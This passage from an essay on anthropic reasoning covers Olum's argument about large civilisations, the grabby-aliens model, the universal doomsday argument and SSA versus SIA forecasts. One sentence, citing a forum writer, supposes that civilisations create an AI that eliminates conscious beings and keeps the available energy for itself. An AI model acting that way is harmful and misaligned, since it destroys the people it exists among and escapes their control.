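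$$p(t)=p_0\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the time since the galaxy formed, $p_0$ is the eventual probability, and $\tau$ measures how long conditions remain hostile. On Olum's assumptions, $p_0$ is at least 10%. If $\tau$ is much longer than $t$, few civilisations have become large, even though many eventually will. Ćirković prefers this explanation to the idea that nearly all civilisations destroy themselves, because it requires no guesses about alien societies.

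However, "much longer" has to mean about a hundred million times longer. For half of all observers to live in small civilisations, $p(t)$ must be about $10^{-9}$. If $p_0$ is 10%, $t/\tau$ must then be about $10^{-8}$, so if $t$ is 10 billion years, $\tau$ must be about $10^{18}$ years. Even if $\tau$ were 100 billion years, ten times $t$, only about one observer in ten million would live in a small civilisation.

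Ćirković also considers a version with several critical steps, each with its own timescale. He writes that one timescale much longer than $t$ is enough, but the same arithmetic applies. Eight steps, each with a $\tau$ of 100 billion years, would reduce $p(t)$ by the required factor of about $10^8$. These steps would have to come between our stage and a galaxy-wide civilisation. The evolution of complex life, one of his examples, delays both small and large civilisations, so it doesn't directly change the ratio between them.

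It could change the ratio indirectly, if civilisations have appeared so recently that hardly any have had time to spread. But this requires them to appear almost simultaneously. Even if the number of civilisations that have ever arisen grows as the sixth power of the age of the universe, 64% of those so far arose more than a billion years ago.

Ćirković's answer also depends on counting only observers who exist now. He accepts that the conflict will return in the distant future, when large civilisations are common. If our reference class includes future observers, the conflict already exists because, as Olum points out, expanding civilisations will hold an even greater share of everyone who ever lives. Whether to include future observers is disputed. According to *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, Ćirković and Balbi later argued that being typical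 in time is not a well-defined idea.

### Leaving some observers out

We can still believe that large civilisations are common if we exclude their members from the reference class. Perhaps advanced beings are so unlike us that we shouldn't reason as if we could have been one of them, or perhaps each advanced civilisation is a single mind. Olum replies that some civilisations might colonise their galaxies without changing in either of these ways, and that if only about one civilisation in a billion did so, these civilisations would hold half of all observers.

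The forum writer Lorec, in *Re Hanson’s Grabby Aliens*, suggests that most civilisations accidentally create an artificial intelligence that eliminates conscious beings and keeps the available energy for itself. This could empty most large civilisations of observers, but even if it happened to 99% of Olum's large civilisations, only one observer in a million would be in a small one.

Perhaps only members of small civilisations wonder about the sizes of civilisations, because large ones settled the question long ago. We might then compare ourselves only with others who are wondering. Olum objects that the same rule would undermine ordinary physics. When he wrote, physicists were still looking for a particle called the Higgs boson, but experiments had ruled out a mass of 75 GeV. Colliders would almost certainly have produced a Higgs boson of that mass, though in an infinite universe a few civilisations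 would have run the same experiments and seen nothing by chance. We can reject 75 GeV only because so few observers would be that unlucky. Civilisations that have found the particle no longer wonder about its mass. If we left them out, everyone remaining would have seen nothing even if the mass were 75 GeV, so our own failure to see the particle would not be evidence against that mass.

In *Defining civilization utilizing anthropic reasoning*, Pimbblet instead redefines a civilisation. We can draw its boundary around a country, the Earth or the galaxy, and he proposes counting only observers we have directly observed. At present these are all on Earth, so we are typical of them. He concludes that anthropic reasoning is sound and that our theories are probably mistaken. Perhaps few civilisations grow large, the universe is finite or colonisation is nearly impossible.

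This makes us typical by definition. Someone assigned to a group of 10 in Olum's letter experiment could likewise count only the people they have met, and would then never be surprised to be in a small group. The definition also gives us no reason to think that theories about unobserved civilisations are mistaken, because if those civilisations don't count, our position no longer conflicts with any theory about them.

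### Perhaps we already belong to one

*The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World Cosmologies* also proposes that we could be part of a galactic civilisation without knowing it. This proposal keeps the sampling rule, the reference class and the belief in large civilisations, but drops the belief that ours is small.

For this to work, a substantial share of the people in large civilisations must not know they belong to one. Olum sees no reason why a civilisation would divide itself like that. He adds that united civilisations would expand faster than isolated colonies and so would contain most of the people.

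A large civilisation might, however, have a reason to simulate its own past. Tristan Cook considers this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, using Bostrom's estimate that the resources of our supercluster of galaxies could run $10^{29}$ human lives per second. Using $10^{-17}$ of those resources for one second would be enough to simulate $10^{12}$ lives, more than all the humans so far. Most people who seem to live on an early Earth might then be simulated. But all the people who seem to live there, simulated or not, could still be a tiny minority of observers. Our situation would then remain very surprising if we were drawn at random from all observers.

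### Is a one-in-a-billion surprise a conflict?

Olum states that when observations violate a theory's predictions "at the level of one in a billion, the theory must be rejected". Ho and Monton (2004), in *Anthropic reasoning does not conflict with observation*, reply that improbable observations are unavoidable. Their character Barb measures her home at 917.354628 square feet. Fewer than one observer in a billion has a home of exactly that size, but this is no cause for alarm, because any precise measurement would have been just as improbable. Likewise, someone whose civilisation has colonised exactly 17,000 galaxies belongs to a tiny minority.

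An improbable observation counts against a theory only if some rival theory makes it more probable. Ho and Monton accept that being in a small civilisation could favour a theory on which all civilisations are small, but say that how much this affects our beliefs depends on how plausible that theory was to begin with.

They are right that Olum's rule is too strict, but the distinction between small and large civilisations isn't as arbitrary as Barb's decimals. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a theory on which all civilisations are small makes our observation about $10^8$ times as probable as Olum's assumptions do. Even if we had given that theory only a one in a million chance, the odds would now favour it by more than 100 to 1. Olum's assumptions would remain more probable only if we had given it less than about a one in a hundred million chance. For someone who accepts SSA, the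 observation is therefore strong evidence that large civilisations are rare or outside the reference class. The observation doesn't help us choose between explanations such as extinction and the impossibility of space travel, since we are equally likely to be in a small civilisation under either.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), if both theories predict the same number of civilisations, the extra weight that Olum's assumptions gain from their many observers cancels the factor of $10^8$ against them. Finding ourselves in a small civilisation then gives us hardly any reason to think large ones are rare.

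Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use SIA in this way. They note that most observers would presumably belong to vast, long-lived civilisations, but that we also know we belong to a civilisation at a human stage, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in a region that no expanding civilisation has filled. They therefore favour theories that predict many observers with this information, however many people live in large civilisations.

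Vilenkin's rule of drawing civilisations instead of people also removes the conflict, because ours then has a 90% chance of being small. However, the rule gives each member of a small civilisation $10^9$ times the probability of each member of a large one.

### Expanding civilisations and our early date

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, also use a sample of civilisations, to explain why humanity has appeared so early. They assume that life must pass through $n$ very improbable steps to reach our level. The chance of completing them all within time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance. Many stars will last far longer than the sun, so most advanced life should appear on their planets in the distant future. Hanson and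 colleagues calculate that over 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that expanding civilisations limit how late a civilisation like ours can begin. These "grabby" civilisations spread at a constant speed, visibly change the space they control and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. A civilisation that begins in empty space, as ours did, must therefore begin early, before grabby civilisations have filled the universe.

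The model has three parameters. The history of life on Earth suggests the number of steps, and the current date suggests how often expanding civilisations arise. We see none, which suggests that they expand at over half the speed of light, because a civilisation spreading that fast would usually reach us soon after its light did. Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that each will eventually control 100,000 to 30 million galaxies.

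Their use of the current date depends on treating humanity as a random draw from the places and times where expanding civilisations begin. They argue that this is reasonable even if our descendants never expand, just as someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they think they could jump, without jumping.

This may explain why a civilisation like ours begins early, but it makes Olum's problem worse. Hanson and colleagues count small galaxies, with an average of only $10^8$ stars, but with as many people per star as Olum assumes, a civilisation with 100,000 galaxies would still have $10^{21}$ members. Half of all observers would live in civilisations like ours only if there were $10^{11}$ of these for each larger one. Lorec makes the same objection without the numbers, arguing that if the universe will later be full of conscious aliens, the model doesn't explain why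 any particular person finds themselves living before them.

Cook describes the model as an implicit use of SSA with a reference class that leaves out members of expanding civilisations. He repeated the analysis with different sampling rules and with broad ranges of values for the unknown quantities. With his middle set of starting assumptions about the number of steps, these were the probabilities that we are alone in the observable universe:

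| Rule | Probability that we are alone |
|---|---|
| SSA, without members of expanding civilisations | 85% |
| SSA, with all observers (none simulated) | 89% |
| SIA | less than 0.1% |

The choice between SSA and SIA matters far more here than the choice between the two reference classes. Cook's first row conflicts with the conclusion of Hanson and colleagues, who used a similar reference class and found that expanding civilisations are common. In *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson attributes the disagreement to Cook's starting assumptions, which favour few difficult steps and short-lived planets. Cook's median for the longest time that any planet stays habitable is about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion. If long-lived planets can't produce civilisations, our date is not especially early and there is less need for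 a deadline to explain it.

### Larger than most, but not than most people's

Olum's prediction is compatible with Gott's claim that our civilisation is probably larger than the median one. Suppose that 80% of civilisations have 10 million members, 10% have 10 billion (roughly our size) and 10% have $10^{19}$. Ours is then larger than 80% of civilisations and a thousand times the size of the median one, but all except about one in a billion observers live in a civilisation a billion times larger than ours.

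Olum's assumptions conflict with the earlier 95% upper limit on the average population of a civilisation, which was 20 times our own, or 140 billion. In Olum's example the average is $10^{18}$, about seven million times higher. The limit is still right for at least 95% of observers, but we would be among the few for whom it is wrong. If we trust the limit, we have already accepted that large civilisations are rare, because at most one civilisation in 70 million can then be galaxy-wide.

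Simpson's models avoid the conflict because he adjusts them so that the median individual lives among 7 billion people, and because he considers only civilisations confined to one planet. Without that restriction, even his power-law model would put about 18% of observers in civilisations of $10^{19}$ or more individuals.

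## What our birth rank adds to the estimate

About 100 billion people have been born so far, so someone alive today has a birth rank of about $10^{11}$. The total number of people who will ever be born, humanity's final size, must be at least this large. This rank is also evidence about other civilisations, since few observers would have such a low rank if most civilisations went on to have many trillions of members.

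### Numbered balls in urns

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson works with urns instead of people, because he thinks we find it hard to be impartial about our own extinction. Each urn represents a civilisation and each ball represents an observer. Someone numbers the balls in each urn from 1 upwards, in the order they went in, then pours all the balls into one big urn and draws one, numbered $r$.

As with class sizes, an urn's chance of supplying the ball is proportional to its size $N$. But only one of its balls has the number $r$. Multiplying the size-biased distribution by this chance of $1/N$ gives

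$$\frac{N\,p(N)}{\mu}\times\frac{1}{N}=\frac{p(N)}{\mu}\qquad\text{for } N\ge r,$$

and zero for smaller urns, which have no ball numbered $r$. The two factors of $N$ cancel, so the ball is equally likely to have come from any urn that holds at least $r$ balls.

Suppose the students in each of the courses of 80, 15 and 5 are numbered in order of enrolment. A random student has an 80% chance of being in the largest course. But each course has one student number 3, so a student who knows only that they are number 3 is equally likely to be in any of the three. The expected size of their course is therefore 33.3, the same as the group average. Student number 12 is equally likely to be in the course of 80 or the course of 15, and student number 40 must be in the course of 80.

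Birth rank does the same for civilisations. If we knew the distribution of final sizes, the chance that ours will become large would be the share of large civilisations among those that reach our rank. We would have no reason to expect ours to become large just because most observers belong to large civilisations.

### One over the average size

The factor of $1/\mu$ makes no difference when we know the distribution, but it matters when we compare possible distributions. Adding up $p(N)/\mu$ over all sizes from $r$ upwards gives the chance of drawing the number $r$:

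$$P(r)=\frac{\text{share of urns with at least } r \text{ balls}}{\mu}.$$

In one of Simpson's examples, 20 balls are divided among ten urns and numbered from 1 within each urn, and the ball drawn is number 3. The balls might be in ten urns of two, in five urns of three and five of one, or in one urn of eleven and nine of one. The first arrangement has no ball numbered 3, the second has five and the third has one, so the draw favours the second over the third by 5 to 1. The average urn holds two balls in every case, so this ratio comes entirely from the share of urns that hold at least three balls.

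Another example shows the effect of average group size alone. A million balls are divided evenly among an unknown number of urns and numbered from 1 within each urn. A ball drawn at random is number 20. If there are 50,000 urns of 20 balls, 50,000 balls have that number, but if there are 1,000 urns of 1,000 balls, only 1,000 do. Drawing a 20 is therefore 50 times as likely with the smaller urns, which matches the ratio of the average sizes.

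Our birth rank also gives an upper limit on the average civilisation's size without any model of the distribution. Each civilisation has at most $r$ members with ranks up to $r$, so at most a fraction $r/\mu$ of all observers have a rank that low. We can therefore be 95% confident that the average civilisation has at most 20 times as many births as our rank, or 2 trillion. Unlike the earlier limit, this one doesn't require knowing our civilisation's size.

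### Universal doomsday

Olum illustrates the ordinary doomsday argument with two possible totals for humanity, 200 billion people and 200 trillion. Suppose that all civilisations end up with one of these two sizes, and that large ones are either 1% or 50% of the total. We think these two hypotheses equally likely, so before considering our rank we give our own civilisation a 25.5% chance of becoming large. Under SSA, our rank then changes the probabilities as follows:

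| | 1% of civilisations are large | 50% of civilisations are large |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 2.2 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Chance that a random observer is in a large civilisation | 91% | 99.9% |
| Chance that a random observer is among the first 200 billion in their civilisation | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an observer with such a rank is in a large civilisation | 1% | 50% |
| Probability before we consider our rank | 50% | 50% |
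| Probability after we consider our rank | 97.9% | 2.1% |

Every civilisation of either size has one person with a birth rank of 100 billion. That rank is about 45 times as probable under the first hypothesis, because 100 trillion is about 45 times 2.2 trillion. Our chance of becoming large is now 97.9% of 1% plus 2.1% of 50%, or about 2%.

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, call this kind of argument "universal doomsday". Our rank suggests that long-lived civilisations are rare everywhere, and this applies to our civilisation just as it does to any other.

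The ordinary doomsday argument considers humanity alone. A birth rank of 100 billion is 1,000 times as likely with 200 billion humans in total as with 200 trillion, so an initial 25.5% chance of humanity becoming large would fall to about 1 in 2,900. The universal argument leaves that chance at 1 in 50 because it allows that we may be early members of one of many large civilisations.

The two arguments also give us reason to worry more about different dangers. In an example from Knobe and colleagues, our rank is no reason to think that a particular asteroid is heading for the earth, because its orbit doesn't affect other solar systems. But our rank does make it more likely that solar systems like ours tend to form with more asteroids than we thought, because that would make civilisations everywhere shorter-lived.

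As Gerig (2012) points out in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, their original calculation wrongly applies Bayes's rule to the share of civilisations that are short-lived, as if that share were the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose we already knew that half of all civilisations became large. With the two sizes above, the calculation would reduce this share to 0.1%, although our birth rank can't change a share that we already know. Gerig instead updates the probabilities of different theories about the share, as in the table. Earlier versions of the argument with many civilisations found no doomsday effect because they let a fair coin decide each civilisation's fate, which fixes the share at one half and leaves nothing to learn about it.

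### How pessimistic should we be?

The fall from 25.5% to 2% depends on the two hypotheses we chose. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, allow the share of large civilisations, $f$, to take any value from 0 to 1. If large civilisations are $R$ times the size of small ones, a randomly drawn observer has a rank that occurs in both kinds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+f(R-1)}.$$

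They multiply this by the prior probability of each value of $f$ and then average $f$ over the result. These are the results for several priors, some of them calculated from their formulas:

| Prior beliefs about survival | $R$ | Chance of becoming large before considering rank | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value of $f$ is equally likely | 1 million | 50% | 7% |
| Two independent threats, with every survival rate equally likely for each | 1 million | 25% | 1% |
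| Five such threats | 1 million | 3% | 0.02% |
| About three threats, each survived by half of civilisations; much longer lists extremely unlikely | 1 billion | 37% | 2% to 3% |
| The same, but with longer lists less unlikely | 1 billion | 40% | 0.0004% |

If every value of $f$ is equally likely beforehand, our chance of becoming large, after accounting for our birth rank, is approximately $1/\ln R$. The logarithm grows so slowly that even if large civilisations were a billion times the size of small ones, this chance would still be about 5%, compared with one in a billion under the ordinary argument.

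The last two rows start from nearly the same chance of survival and the same average number of threats, but their conclusions differ by a factor of several thousand. In the fourth row, the probability of facing $n$ threats falls like the tail of a bell curve. In the fifth, that probability falls by only a quarter with each additional threat, while the chance of surviving them all falls by half, so our birth rank greatly increases the weight of long lists of threats.

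In a simple test, Gerig and colleagues assign a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that only one civilisation in a billion becomes large. If $R$ is large enough, this hypothesis alone limits our own civilisation's chance of becoming large to about 1 in 1,000. The answer therefore depends heavily on the probabilities we give to extreme hypotheses, which are the hardest to estimate.

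### Does SIA restore the original chance?

If both hypotheses in our example have the same number of civilisations, the one in which half are large has about 45 times as many observers. SIA gives that hypothesis more weight because it has more observers. This exactly cancels the effect of our birth rank, so the chance that our civilisation becomes large returns to 25.5%. Knobe and colleagues accept that SIA cancels every form of the doomsday argument, but they leave open whether to adopt SIA. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about SIA.

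Simpson denies that SIA helps. Suppose we know the total number of observers in the universe but not how they are grouped. Both hypotheses then have the same number of observers, so SIA doesn't change their relative probabilities, and our rank is still evidence for the smaller groups. This is true for every possible total, so giving more weight to larger totals changes nothing, provided that the total is independent of the grouping.

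Each civilisation that gets as far as ours has exactly one person with our rank. Under SIA, once we know our rank, the weight of each hypothesis is therefore its prior probability times the number of such civilisations:

| What both hypotheses have in common | Civilisations if 1% are large | Civilisations if 50% are large | Our chance of becoming large under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 civilisations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25.5% |
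| 100 quadrillion people | about 45,500 | 1,000 | 2% |

Simpson and his opponents agree about the arithmetic but disagree about whether our beliefs about the sizes of civilisations should be independent of the number of civilisations or of the total number of people. Under SSA the answer is 2% in both rows, because SSA uses only the share of observers who have our rank.

Holding the number of civilisations fixed seems more natural for someone who accepts SIA. The number that reach our stage depends on how many suitable planets there are and how often intelligence evolves on them. Whether they then become large depends on later events, such as wars and attempts at space travel. If we hold the total number of people fixed instead, a universe in which civilisations usually survive must have started with far fewer of them. Simpson says that a given total is as likely to come from many small groups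 as from one large one, but gives no mechanism that would reduce the number of civilisations when they become larger.

One possible mechanism is that large civilisations take up space where small ones could have appeared. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* models the number of civilisations in our position as proportional to the rate at which they appear in empty space, multiplied by the fraction of space that expanding civilisations have not yet filled. If large civilisations had filled half of space, they would therefore halve the number of civilisations appearing now, whereas Simpson's assumption requires a 45-fold reduction in our example.

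The doomsday argument could also return if theories of larger universes deserve lower prior probabilities, as Olum suggests they might. If we measure a universe by its number of people and reduce the prior in proportion, the reduction cancels SIA's extra weight and the answer returns to 2%. If we measure it by volume, two universes of equal volume get the same prior and the answer stays at 25.5%.

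Simpson also objects to treating our existence as evidence. If all you know about a lottery is that a certain set of six numbers came up at some point, you can't conclude that there have been many draws, because some set was bound to come up. If you had chosen the numbers beforehand, their appearance would be evidence of many draws. Simpson treats our existence like numbers reported afterwards, whereas under SIA it is like numbers chosen beforehand. The lottery doesn't settle this, because it is the same disagreement as whether existing is like winning a place in Olum's experiment or like having a guaranteed one.

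Brewer and colleagues reach the factor of $1/\mu$ without fixing the total. They multiply the probability that someone with all your characteristics exists by the probability that you are that person rather than another observer. If your characteristics include your birth rank, the first probability is proportional to the number of civilisations that reach that rank. The second is one over the total number of observers. With $G$ civilisations, all of which reach your rank, the product is proportional to $G/(G\mu)$, and $G$ cancels, leaving $1/\mu$. The statistician Radford Neal uses only the first probability, which gives the same answer as SIA here.

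Gerig tries to keep the idea behind SIA but avoid the cancellation. He supposes that people are random draws from a finite pool of possible people. His illustrative pool size is $2^{10^{15}}$, based on the number of possible neural connections in a human brain. In a universe with far more people than that, nearly every possible person exists, probably many times over. Your existence is then almost certain whether civilisations are large or small, so it no longer favours large ones. Gerig assumes that you are equally likely to be any of your copies, so a low rank is again evidence for small civilisations. This departs from SIA, which would count each copy as a separate observer and still favour the universe with more of them.

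### Where the 1/N² comes from

To get a numerical forecast, Simpson assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a Pareto distribution, with a minimum size $N_m$ and an exponent $\alpha$ greater than 1:

$$p(N)=\frac{\alpha N_m^{\alpha}}{N^{\alpha+1}},\qquad \mu=\frac{\alpha N_m}{\alpha-1}.$$

He gives equal prior weight to equal proportional steps in the minimum size, which makes the prior proportional to $1/N_m$. The probability that our civilisation has final size $N$, for $N$ at or above our rank, is then proportional to

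$$\int_0^N \frac{p(N)}{\mu}\,\frac{dN_m}{N_m}=\frac{\alpha-1}{N^{\alpha+1}}\int_0^N N_m^{\alpha-2}\,dN_m=\frac{1}{N^2}.$$

The chance that the final size is more than $k$ times our rank is therefore $1/k$. There is an even chance that more than 200 billion people will ever live, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that more than 100 trillion will.

The result does not depend on the exponent $\alpha$, which Simpson takes as a sign that it applies broadly. It does apply beyond Pareto distributions, because any other shape with a finite average would also give $1/N^2$, as long as we stretched it by an unknown factor and gave equal weight to equal proportional steps in that factor. The forecast therefore comes from assuming that sizes have no typical scale, not from the distribution's particular shape.

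It is also the same as the standard Bayesian doomsday argument for a single civilisation, which Lacki derives by multiplying a prior of $1/N$ by a chance of $1/N$ of having our rank. Including other civilisations, as Simpson does, doesn't change the result. If we use SIA and hold the number of civilisations fixed, the factor of $1/\mu$ drops out and the same integral gives $1/N$ instead of $1/N^2$. The total probability is then infinite, because every tenfold range of sizes counts equally, such as 100 billion to a trillion and a trillion to 10 trillion. We can't make a forecast unless we add an upper limit on size.

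Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, argues that the doomsday argument only returns the prior we put into it. He compares totals of $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ with totals of $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$. If every whole number is equally likely beforehand, the two ranges are equally likely once we take our rank into account. With a prior of $1/N$, the lower range ends up a million times as likely. Lampton attributes this factor to the prior, but a prior of $1/N$ gives the two ranges equal weight, so the factor comes from our rank. The uniform prior makes the upper range a million times as likely, and our rank cancels that advantage. Lampton is right that the conclusion depends on the prior, but our rank favours the lower range by a factor of a million in both cases.

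A similar dispute about durations helps to show when the $1/N^2$ is reasonable. Under Gott's rule, something has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that learning something's age only rules out durations shorter than that age. Something that lasts longer is more likely to be in progress at a random moment but less likely to be at any given age, and these two factors cancel, as they do for the urns. Gott's rule then requires a prior of $1/T^2$, which Caves considers appropriate only when we can't identify any relevant time scale. For example, we know roughly how long dogs live, so we wouldn't give a ten-year-old dog an even chance of reaching twenty.

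Such a rule can be right for about half of all members without being right for half of those with a particular rank. If all 100 numbered students guess that their course has at most twice as many students as their own number, 52 of them are right. But only a third of those with the number 3 are right, and the one student with the number 40 is certain to be right.

Sometimes data support a prior close to $1/T^2$. Olum examined Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Leaving out a few very long runs, the frequency of a running time $T$ peaked at 50 to 100 days and then fell roughly as $T^{-1.7}$. This helps explain why Gott's predictions for long-running shows did well. We have no such data for civilisations, but we do know some relevant scales, such as the number of people a planet can support and the number of stars in a galaxy. Olum expects humanity either to die out fairly soon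 or to colonise the galaxy. A scale-free prior leaves out this kind of information.

*Doomsday: A Response to Simpson's Second Question* (2020) makes a related objection to Simpson's comparison of birth rank with position on a map. We can check whether a location is typical because we can see the whole map, but we have records only of the past. We can still assign probabilities to the future, but we have to rely on a prior to do so.

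### From births to years

Under the $1/N^2$ forecast, the chance that the next birth will be the last is one over the number of births so far. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, notes that under the $1/T^2$ prior the death rate is likewise always one over the age. Simpson assumes 140 million births a year, so the yearly risk of extinction starts at 140 million divided by 100 billion, or 0.14%. He also allows our rank to be up to three times higher or lower than 100 billion, giving equal weight to equal proportional steps. This raises the average risk to about 0.17%, which he approximates as 0.2%.

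If $B$ more people would be born by some date, the chance that humanity dies out before then is $B/(B+r)$. Simpson reports a 13% chance of extinction during the twenty-first century. With the same range of ranks, the formula gives 12% for the 84 years that were left when he wrote and 14% for a full hundred years. The chance of extinction passes 50% in about 700 years, when another 100 billion people would have been born. By then the yearly risk would have halved, because the total number of births would have doubled.

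Simpson compares the 13% with a 19% estimate from a study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Simpson's figure combines our birth rank and the current birth rate with a scale-free prior, and with either SSA or the assumption that the total number of observers is independent of how they are grouped. It uses no information about nuclear weapons, pandemics or any other threat, so the similarity is weak support.

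The number of years also depends on whom we count and how often they are born. Brewer and colleagues point out that a broader reference class, such as the whole genus *Homo*, gives us a higher birth rank and therefore a longer forecast for that class. If the birth rate fell to a tenth of its present level, the 700 years would become 7,000. Simpson notes that much longer lives could allow such a fall, but this would not lengthen the forecast if we should be counting moments of experience instead of whole lives, because a longer life contains more moments.
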